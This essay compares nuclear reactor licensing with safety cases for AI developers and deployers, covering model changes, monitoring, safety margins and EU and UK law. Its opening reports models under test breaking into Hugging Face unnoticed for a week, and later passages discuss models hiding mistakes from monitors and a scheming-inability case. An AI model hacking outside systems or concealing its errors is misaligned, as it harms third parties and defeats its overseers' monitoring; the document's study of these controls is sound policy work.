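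In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. No deployer's safety case could have protected Hugging Face, which was neither the developer of the models nor a customer using them. In September Anthropic disclosed another AI hacking incident, which CBS News described as the fourth of its kind.

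At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the activities it considered riskiest, and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. It then paused part of its training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended the monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the work has been very costly and has delayed its research. An ALARP assessment could count those costs, but the company could refuse the measures only if it showed that the costs were grossly disproportionate to the risk to outsiders.

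By November OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and again before release. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, because it knows least about the model's behaviour then. After release it relies more on the model's training and on controls around the product.

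At the research stage, a developer needs something like a site-specific safety case for its own premises. The case has to cover the developer's actual computers, staff and network connections, which a generic case for customers would leave out, and the developer has to make it before testing has shown what the model can do. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes, as a limitation of the company's assessment, the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". An inability argument based on a smaller model could therefore fail during the training of a larger one.

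In the same report, Anthropic also judges that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. Its staff may give models more access to important systems than a typical customer would. Anthropic's claim concerns its own models and may not apply to every developer.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of that work. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, since decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection applies to dividing the demonstration between companies. A developer providing a generic case would have to explain how it trained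 the model as well as how the finished model performed in tests. Otherwise, a deployer could not tell whether a good result came from careful development or from tests that missed a problem.

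## Whether a changing model can have a fixed safety case

The fourth premise is that the model stays the same after assessment, or changes only in a controlled way. GDA meets this premise by freezing the design, which suits a product that changes slowly. ONR's indicative timescale for a full assessment is 48 months, and the result lasts ten years.

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a version of it for biologists and two newer models. A 48-month assessment of GPT-6 Astra begun in August 2026 would end in August 2030. If OpenAI replaced its best model every three months, GPT-6 Astra would by then be 16 models behind the newest.

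Assessments of AI models can be much shorter. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Signatories must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed. At that rate, a developer would update its report about 20 times during a ten-year DAC.

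A quick assessment helps a deployer only if the model then stays the same long enough for the deployer to use the result. Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks on their exercise for the fictional RobotCorp, about as long as OpenAI took to move from an unreleased GPT-6 Astra to its successors.

### Which changes would reopen an assessment

ONR may reassess a reactor when a change affects the basis of its original judgement. The table shows how that rule would apply to five kinds of change to an AI model.

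| Change | Example | Would an equivalent change reopen a nuclear assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | The developer trains the model further and keeps the product name | Yes, and probably most of it |
| New instructions, filters or routing | The provider starts sending simple requests to a smaller model | Yes, for every argument that relies on the old arrangement |
| New tools or longer runs | An agent that could only suggest code can now run it for hours unattended | Yes, if this goes beyond the assumptions of use |
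| Fine-tuning by the deployer | A bank trains the model on its own letters | Yes, because the licensee has altered the accepted design |
| Changes to openly released weights | A stranger trains a downloaded model to stop refusing requests | No real equivalent, because nobody has licensed the stranger |

Changes to a model's weights are the hardest to fit within a fixed safety case. A reactor vendor that fits a larger pump can use its drawings and calculations to work out what else the pump affects. Further training changes a huge number of weights at once, and nobody can trace how each change will alter the model's behaviour. The developer would have to repeat most of its tests to find out which parts of the safety case still held.

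The deployer may not know that the model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that companies often rely on models that a supplier can update without notice. After a version change, RobotCorp's rule limits the agent to suggesting code, but the rule would not take effect if Google changed the model and kept the version name.

Other changes come from outside both companies. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate ordinary software through its screens and menus. It warns that redesigned screens, new permission prompts and changes to tools or add-ons can bring back risks even when the basic system stays the same. If a software company put a "delete" button where "save" used to be, an agent that clicked in the same place as before could lose a file.

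An agent can also change through use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that an agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when its operator approved it. It recommends that developers check new information before the agent stores it long term, and save checkpoints of the agent's memory so that the operator can restore an earlier one.

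Anyone who downloads a model's openly released weights can keep an exact copy for as long as they like, so a deployer can freeze an open model more reliably than one that runs on its developer's computers. But the developer cannot correct or withdraw the copies, or control what other people do to them.

### How far behaviour moves

In 2026 measurements, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused only about a third as many biological questions as GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot even when its weights are frozen.

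The other is SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its outer filters, rarely refused dangerous requests in an early version but always refused them in a later one. That update made the model safer, but it also shows that results from one version can fail to hold for the next. Both measurements count refusals on particular sets of questions, not harm.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less useful to a deployer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* draws on 112 earlier studies and lists fine-tuning among the things that change a system's risks, but does not measure by how much. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and further training is one reason to update a safety report. Neither document would help a bank predict how training a model on the bank's own letters would affect the model's refusals. The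 bank would have to test the model again, and it might not have the developer's tests for dangerous abilities.

### When only knowledge changes

A model can become more dangerous while its weights, filters and tools stay the same, because people find better ways to draw out what it can already do. Researchers call this elicitation. Testers try to keep ahead by giving the model more computing time, better tools and extra training. Under the Code, they should at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Those people also improve, so a test that matched their skill in January might fall short by June.

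Signatories have to update their report if better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, or if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. A developer might therefore have to revisit its safety case because of an incident or near miss involving a competitor's model.

In nuclear regulation, new information can similarly lead ONR to reconsider a DAC. A vendor that brings ONR a design fixed several years earlier must show that it has taken account of new research, operating experience and changes in the security threat.

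The main difference is speed. Engineers usually learn about a weakness in a reactor through research, inspections or accidents elsewhere, and can often fix it at the next shutdown. Someone who finds a better prompting method can publish it in an afternoon, and others can immediately use it on every copy of the model. An AI safety case would have to treat such discoveries as routine.

### Assessing the process instead of the version

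A regulator could assess the developer's safeguards and its procedure for changing the model, and leave the assessment of each version to the developer. ONR already does some of this in GDA, where it agrees the vendor's change-control procedure and checks that the vendor uses it.

Under the Code, each signatory writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces risk, and a separate report on each model. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the reasons for accepting its risks, the signatory must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

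The separate report is necessary because an assessor who has examined only the procedure knows that the developer will test the next model, but not whether the model will pass. Safeguards can also become inadequate without changing. A filter that stops a novice using a weak model may fail once a stronger model can help the novice disguise the request. A claim about safeguards therefore has to state how capable a model they can handle, and the developer has to check that each new version is below that level.

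### A margin that runs out

A developer can leave a gap between what its model can do now and the level at which it would become dangerous, so that the safety case still holds if the model improves somewhat. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, for tests that understate the model's abilities, and for people getting around its safeguards.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and now scores 80. Each month the developer's own improvements add 4 points, and better prompting by users adds 1. The margin lasts:

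(100 − 80) ÷ (4 + 1) = 4 months

If the developer stops changing the model, only users' improvements reduce the margin, and it lasts 20 months. If development continues at the same pace, the margin would have to be 240 points to outlast a 48-month assessment, and even a model that scored zero would be too close to the limit.

Google DeepMind has relied on a margin of this kind. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets alert thresholds below the levels the company considers dangerous. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level.

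The reviewers were uneasy that DeepMind's argument depended on Gemini being poor at stealth or at understanding its own situation. Some of the abilities behind these skills also make a product more useful, so the developer is trying to improve abilities that its safety case needs to stay weak. The reviewers recommended that the safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A margin also cannot help once a model has passed the limit. OpenAI has already classed its most capable models at the highest level for hacking, so the safety case for those models has to rest on safeguards.

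### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a milder version of the same problem, because manufacturers want to improve the AI in a device after it goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how a manufacturer can have its planned changes reviewed along with the device.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once FDA has cleared the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains which changes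 still need a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA's guidance documents are not legally enforceable.

These plans go further than GDA's change control, because ONR does not approve a list of changes beforehand. An AI developer might agree that it could replace a filter whenever the new one stopped at least as many harmful requests as the old one on a set test and wrongly blocked no more than 1% of harmless requests. Deployers could rely on those two figures without knowing how the filter worked. The developer would need to update the test regularly, because users would find requests that the old version did not cover.

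The approach suits filters, standing instructions and some fine-tuning. For example, a developer could let customers train the model on their own documents as long as they then ran a set of safety tests and reported the results.

It works much less well for new weights. A device that looks for tumours has one purpose, and the manufacturer can check an updated version against scans that doctors have already diagnosed. A general model has no comparable test that covers all its uses. The developer often discovers what a new version can do only after training it, so it can't describe the effect of the change in advance.

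### Keeping the case live

As Feakins and colleagues stress, engineers have long treated safety cases as documents that change throughout a system's life. British licensees already have to keep theirs up to date. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that research was still needed on when and how developers should update AI safety cases after deployment.

Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer the same year, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* summarises. Their system links the claims in a safety case to measurements, called safety performance indicators, and partly automates revising the case when the measurements change. They demonstrated it on a safety case about hacking.

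RobotCorp might claim, for example, that engineers catch at least 95% of the faults it deliberately hides in test code. If the share fell to 90%, the claim would fail, and so would any argument that relied on it. RobotCorp would then restrict the agent until the company found the cause.

A later paper, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), describes a more detailed method. Engineers mark in advance the parts of a safety case that rest on monitoring or on evidence they have yet to gather, and an update or a persistent alarm reopens those parts. They then decide which to redo first, based on cost and importance to safety, and whether each needs a mathematical proof, a simulation or human review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning systems, calls the general approach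 "continuous recertification".

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines such as robots and vehicles, argues that engineers still lack principled rules for how new evidence should strengthen or overturn a claim. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most research on monitoring specifies safeguards for one part of a system without connecting them to the requirements and evidence behind the whole safety case.

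Frequent changes also make it hard to collect enough evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 30,000 tasks would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

About 30,000 tasks without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A deployer that ran 500 tasks a day would need 60 days. If the model changed every 30 days, and results from one version were not evidence about the next, the deployer would never reach 30,000. The developer could get there much faster by combining the results of all its customers. But it often cannot tell whether a task went wrong. Only RobotCorp, for example, knows whether the agent's code made an arm move too fast. Customers would have to share their results, and the developer would have to allow for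 differences between them.

Counting mistakes also fails if the model hides them. The Singapore Consensus recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

A deployer can use an indicator to detect that the safety case has failed, but the indicator cannot stop the model from changing. For harms that happen quickly and only once, the warning may come too late.

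### Showing that a new model is no riskier

A developer can also compare a new model with a reference model that has already passed an assessment. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The new model must also have no known differences, for instance in its tools or safeguards, that the developer could expect to raise the risk materially.

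A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. This exemption is most useful for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A developer's next flagship will usually be more capable, so it will often fail the benchmark test.

Small increases could add up if each model served as the reference for the next. If every model scored 2% higher than the last, the twentieth successor would score about 49% higher than the original. The Code appears to prevent this by requiring the reference model to have completed the full assessment itself. Models that were on sale before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt if there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable, so some comparisons may start from a model that nobody has assessed under the Code.

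Benchmark scores would not be enough in every case. GPT-Rosalind-6 should have the same underlying abilities as GPT-6 Astra, but its refusals are weaker, and OpenAI would still have to argue that checking its customers makes up for that.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone discovers a serious flaw. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, a deployer could be relying on a comparison that is no longer valid.

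Showing that a new model is no riskier than the old one does not meet the ALARP test either. The new model may still lack a cheap safeguard that has become available since. A vendor renewing its DAC would have to consider such a safeguard.

### What a deployer could build on

A deployer needs to know which version it is using, how long that version will remain available and what would invalidate the developer's argument. The most stable arrangement would probably combine several of these replies, with the developer keeping the weights of a named version fixed for a stated period and changing its filters and instructions only under a plan agreed in advance.

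Meanwhile, the developer would use its own change process to prepare the next version, then sell it alongside the current one until deployers had time to repeat their checks. If those checks took 12 weeks and the developer released a version every three months, it would have to support about two versions at a time. The developer would use the margin to help decide how long to sell each version, but could stop sooner because of the monitored indicators.

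Most deployers could rely less on the comparison with an assessed model, because the Code uses it for large-scale risks. A hospital would still have to check whether the replacement model left more allergies out of its summaries.

Keeping an old version on sale also means keeping its flaws. If someone found a way around its safeguards, the developer might have to change it within a day, before any deployer could test the change. RobotCorp could temporarily limit the agent to suggesting code. A hospital that had stopped writing its own summaries might have more difficulty, and would need to have a plan ready.

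The Code requires each developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. That list would be very useful to a deployer, but the developer gives it to the EU's AI Office as part of a report. The developer has to publish a summary of that report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A deployer that wanted the full list would have to negotiate for it.

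## Whether deployers can carry their share

A nuclear licensee must convince ONR that it is competent, and ONR can refuse it permission to build. The fifth premise holds only if AI deployers are competent to carry out their part of the duty and someone has the power to stop those that are not.

### The intelligent customer

A licensee may buy nearly everything from other companies, including the reactor design and much of the analysis in its safety case. ONR accepts this only if the licensee is an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines an intelligent customer as one that can recognise when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and judge the result before accepting it.

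If a consultant calculates how high a flood could rise around the backup generators, the licensee's staff must know whether the consultant is qualified, whether the method and data suit the site, and what the calculation leaves out. They need not be able to do the calculation themselves, but they must be able to challenge the answer and to lead the presentation of the safety case to ONR.

The licensee therefore needs enough competent people of its own to stay in control of safety at all times. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure way to keep them, but accepts staff on loan from a parent company and contractors who work as part of the organisation. It warns that poor decisions about contractors contributed directly to trouble at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactors and to the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

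A new licensee usually knows less about the reactor than the vendor. ONR accepts this before construction, but expects the licensee to plan how it will acquire the vendor's knowledge as it builds and tests the plant. The licensee must also have a "design authority", a group of engineers who understand the whole design and its safety case and who report to the board independently of the staff who run the plant. ONR expects this group to have the power to reject any proposed design change. The licensee has to build this capability even if the vendor owns the design.

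A company can buy help with this. Great British Nuclear (GBN), the government body set up to promote new reactors, planned a separate company to hold the licences for its small modular reactors. GBN also sought an outside engineering firm to give independent advice and support its role as an intelligent customer.

### Permission and punishment

ONR sees an advantage in granting a licence early, because the licence gives it more control over the company. It can then set hold points that depend on how well the organisation has developed. In February, for example, inspectors spent two days examining whether the quality department at Hinkley Point C had enough capable staff for the near and medium term (ONR, *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53844*, 2026).

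ONR can also order improvements and prosecute. ONR's *Hinkley Point C enforcement notices* (2026) records an improvement notice to NNB GenCo in April 2025 and fire safety notices to at least five contractors on one day that December. ONR's *Companies deny offences in relation to nuclear construction site fatality* (2025) reports that NNB GenCo and two contractors pleaded not guilty the same month to health and safety offences over the death of a site supervisor in 2022.

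A company can break the law by failing to do what it promised. Sellafield Ltd, which manages Britain's largest store of radioactive waste, had an approved plan for protecting its computer systems but did not follow it. For example, it did not arrange the annual checks the plan required. The company pleaded guilty, and a court fined it £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs (ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024)). ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

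The case also shows the limits of licensing. The failings lasted four years, and Sellafield Ltd did not respond effectively even though it knew about them and ONR had intervened. A regulator that licensed AI deployers should expect some of them to do the same.

### Thousands of customers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, studied companies and individuals who modify a model that someone else built, by training it further or adding tools and scaffolds. They estimate there are thousands of these "downstream developers". In 2023, a Microsoft service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000. The study does not cover businesses that use a model without changing it, and including them would add many more organisations.

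If a regulator spent one week of an inspector's time on each of those 18,000 organisations, and an inspector worked 45 weeks a year, the first round would take 400 inspector-years. Williams and colleagues also expect the quality of safety cases to fall if many more companies had to write them, because there would be too few experts to write them and too few officials to read them properly.

Deployers range from individuals and start-ups to multinationals, and their skills differ greatly. A regulator could ask less of small companies with minor hazards. ONR already does this for security, publishing simpler guidance for low-category sites with "limited capacity and capability" (ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles*). But a small company can use a powerful model in a dangerous place, so a regulator would have to consider how the model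 is used as well as the size of the company.

Many deployers already understand the dangers of their own work. A hospital knows what can happen if a doctor misses an allergy, and a robot maker knows how fast an arm can safely move. Deployers are less likely to understand how the model fails. A nuclear licensee can hire engineers who have worked on similar reactors, but even an expert in a particular model may be unable to explain why it made a mistake.

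Barrett and colleagues propose a way to test whether the person approving an AI system understands enough to do so. The person writes a claim that they understand enough to make the decision, then has to support it. They must be able to explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise their view of the decision, how they have framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. They also record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

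Like ONR's test, this is about whether the customer can question the work it relies on. Barrett and colleagues devised questions for the fictional RobotCorp but have not tried them on real managers. They think a test is needed partly because companies can now use AI to write safety documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. In the past, writing a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system.

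### What a deployer can see and refuse

A nuclear licensee can obtain the vendor's drawings and calculations, and must understand them before ONR will let it build. A company that uses a model over the internet usually sees only its own requests and the model's replies. It may not know how the developer trained the model or which changes would weaken its safeguards.

A deployer can weaken those safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite experimental evidence that further training on ordinary, harmless datasets can make models less safe. The bank in the previous section could therefore create a risk by training a model on its own letters. Someone who downloads a model's weights can examine and test it more thoroughly, and may be better placed to find and fix such a problem.

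The deployer also has less power to refuse changes. A licensee's design authority can reject a new pump, but a deployer whose supplier replaces the model can often only accept the new version, restrict what it does, or stop using it. Stopping becomes harder as the business depends more on the model. ONR expects licensees to look for this kind of weakness in their supply chains and to plan for the end of a specialised contractor's work. A hospital could similarly keep enough staff who can write summaries without the model.

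### How European law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the company that provides a general-purpose model from the company that builds a product on it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the first keeps the duties that concern the model, and the second takes on those that concern the system.

| Company | Main duties | When the duties apply |
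|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | Same dates |
| Company that modifies a model heavily | Document the change, or meet all the systemic-risk duties if the model is in that class | Same dates |
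| Companies that build or use high-risk systems | Duties that concern the system and its use | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must give certain information to companies that build on their models. This includes the model's intended tasks, the uses the provider allows, the technical requirements for connecting the model to other software, and information about the training and testing data. Providers must offer this information without being asked and keep it up to date. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk.

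The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider itself only if the company uses more than a third as much computing power for training as the original developer did.

Suppose a model took 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A company modifying it would become a provider only after using a third as many, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to modify this model would therefore count as a provider only if it neither knew nor could estimate the original figure.

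A modifier above the limit normally has duties only for the change it made. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet every duty for such models, including notifying the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

Computing power is easy to measure but does not track danger closely. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a model after its main training, such as giving it tools or training it on selected examples. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third limit. Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap.

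The Commission chose a high limit to avoid burdening ordinary businesses, and expects most modifications to fall below it. It published this interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model providers' duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety parts of some machines. For at least 16 months, the Commission can therefore fine a company for failing to document a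 model before the main duties apply to companies that build high-risk products with it.

### American states and the UK

American state laws on advanced AI have mostly focused on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of the most advanced models, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law requires a business to get a licence before using such a model.

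In 2025 Williams and colleagues expected a British bill that would place duties on developers of the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

If RobotCorp were British, the ALARP duty under existing law would already cover its workers and anyone else its robots might injure, whether a person or an AI system wrote the software. Section 6 of the 1974 Act also places duties on anyone who designs or supplies an article for use at work. That would include the robot, but Parliament wrote the section with physical equipment in mind, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model that runs on Google's computers. The developer's legal duty is therefore less certain than the deployer's.

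### What deployers receive

The information that European law requires would help RobotCorp connect a model to its software, but it would help much less with the safety case. The Commission's list does not include how often the model makes mistakes, how it might try to deceive a reviewer, or the conditions under which the developer's safety argument holds.

Developers publish some of this voluntarily in system cards, which describe a model and the tests run before its release. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains how the company reached its judgement about chemical and biological weapons. A robot maker could use a card to learn about a model's general abilities, but would still have to find out whether its own reviewers could catch faults in code that moves a robot arm.

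Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not supply component safety cases, and that RobotCorp's team had only the case Google DeepMind wrote for itself. A nuclear licensee in that position would not meet the intelligent customer test, because it could not check the assumptions in work it relied on.

This evidence comes from a role-playing exercise and a review of one developer's document. A large customer may be able to obtain more under a private contract, but a small one probably cannot. A developer has little reason to prepare a safety case for customers when no regulator asks them for one.

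### Where the duties should fall

The case for placing most duties on developers is mainly practical. There are few of them, they generally have money and expertise, and a safeguard in the model reaches every customer. Many already monitor customers, limit further training and use contracts to forbid some changes to their models, so a law could begin by requiring what the more careful companies do. Small businesses would avoid costs that might keep them out of the market.

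A developer cannot foresee every change that customers will make to a model, and can do little about the model once people have downloaded it. If the law punished developers for whatever their customers did, developers might forbid useful changes or store customers' conversations for long periods. A company could also avoid a rule that applied only to its main business by having a subsidiary do the forbidden training, which a regulator with no power over the subsidiary could not stop directly.

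Placing most duties on deployers would put responsibility where the system is used. If a hospital removed a safeguard, a regulator could act against it without waiting for the developer to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context also supports giving deployers a large share of the duties. The drawbacks are that there are many deployers, the duties would be expensive for small ones, and deployers have a limited view of the model. Companies that thought enforcement unlikely might also ignore the rules.

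A third possibility is to rely on the courts. Under negligence law, a person injured by an AI system can sue a developer or deployer that failed to take reasonable care. Courts can deal with harms that no rule covers, but only after they occur. The injured person also has to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, by contrast, the mine owner had to prove that it could not reasonably have prevented the accident. Williams and colleagues mention a similar reform, under which courts would presume that the company was responsible.

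One proposal would divide responsibility between developers and those who modify their models, in stages. Governments would first publish voluntary guidance. Any later law on developers would require them to consider how customers might modify a model, identify the modifications that could raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and guard against these where feasible. Governments would watch for harm from modified models and place duties on some modifiers if the earlier measures were not enough.

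Those later duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. One warning sign might be heavy use of computing power. Williams and colleagues suggest an initial threshold of around 10% of the amount that brings a model under regulation, which would be 10²⁴ operations if that amount were 10²⁵. Unlike the Commission's limit, this threshold would be one of several signs, so a modification that removed the safeguards using little computing power would still count.

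The modifier would have to register and show either that it had controlled the added risk or that its change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level. It could do the latter by showing that the developer's safety case still held. A licensee does something similar when it shows that its site lies within the generic site envelope. Williams and colleagues also suggest that developers leave a margin for likely modifications and warn customers who are about to exceed it.

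The proposal is better suited to deliberate tampering than to everyday mistakes. A hospital that used a ready-made model unaltered would have no duties under the proposal, even if the model's summaries left out patients' allergies. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few confirmed cases in which a modified model had caused harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. That supports their caution about new duties, but it is little evidence about harm from models that deployers use unchanged.

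A sensible division would therefore depend on the kind of harm. For large-scale misuse, most of the duty should fall on developers, because deployers see too little of it and cannot repair the model. For injuries and errors in a particular workplace, the deployer should keep the main duty, as it does under existing British law, but the developer should have to supply the information the deployer needs to make the judgements the law requires.

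### A larger company in between

Smaller deployers might rely on a company with more expertise, such as a large cloud provider. These providers already host models for thousands of customers. They could keep a model version fixed, record what it does, run filters and restrict what each customer's system can reach. One assessment of these controls could serve all the customers.

But a cloud provider would be more like a vendor that also looked after part of the plant than like a licensee, because it would not have the day-to-day control that ONR requires of licensees. The provider does not decide which nurse reads a summary or how many patients the nurse has to see in an hour.

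A specialist company is a better candidate. Suppose one medical software company sells the same summary tool to 200 hospitals. It could choose the model, write the standing instructions, test the tool on patients' records and write most of the safety case. Each hospital would then need a much shorter case, covering its own records, its staff and what it would do if the tool failed. A regulator could examine the software company closely and inspect a sample of the hospitals.

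The hospitals would still have to understand the conditions in that safety case, and might share an adviser to help them, much as GBN planned to hire an engineering firm. They would also all depend on one supplier, so if it misjudged a new model version, 200 hospitals could make the same mistake on the same day.

### Who could refuse permission

ONR can examine a company before work starts, refuse permission, stop the work later and prosecute. No single body has this combination of powers over AI deployers.

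The European Commission comes closest on the developer's side, since it receives documents from model providers and can fine them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, but this is not an application for permission to sell the model. The AI Act will require an assessment of high-risk systems before sale, although the company can often do it itself.

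Industry regulators are better placed to judge deployers. The US Food and Drug Administration already reviews many medical devices before sale, and HSE can inspect a British factory that uses robots. These regulators know the workplace and its hazards, but would need AI specialists and access to the developer's evidence. A general AI regulator could assess the model and pass its findings to them, as ONR carries its generic assessment into site licensing. No regulator has that role yet. Many deployments, such as a shop's customer-service chat, also have no industry regulator that examines them in advance.

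Developers themselves have the most immediate power to refuse customers. A developer that runs its own model can check customers before giving them access and cut off those that break the conditions, as OpenAI's approval of organisations for GPT-Rosalind-6 illustrates. But the developer earns money from the customers it approves, whereas ONR gains nothing from the electricity a licensee sells.

### An assessment with no licence behind it

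GDA is voluntary, but vendors pay for it because a licensee will later need ONR's permission to build. If no company needed permission to use an AI model, a developer would gain much less from having it assessed.

The assessment would still have some value, because assessors can find faults in time for the developer to fix them, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its outer filters. A published assessment would also help customers choose between models. Williams and colleagues suggest that government guidance could influence how a court judges whether a company took reasonable care, and a respected assessment might do the same.

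ONR can make a licensee finish the work that GDA left open, but no one could make an AI deployer do the same. An AI assessor could recommend that RobotCorp measure how many hidden faults its reviewers catch, but RobotCorp could ignore the advice. A developer could also advertise a favourable result to customers whose use fell well outside the assumptions behind it.

Large buyers could fill part of this gap. A national health service could refuse to buy any model without an independent assessment, write the assumptions of use into its contracts, and check that its hospitals kept to them. But it could not stop a private clinic from buying the same model.
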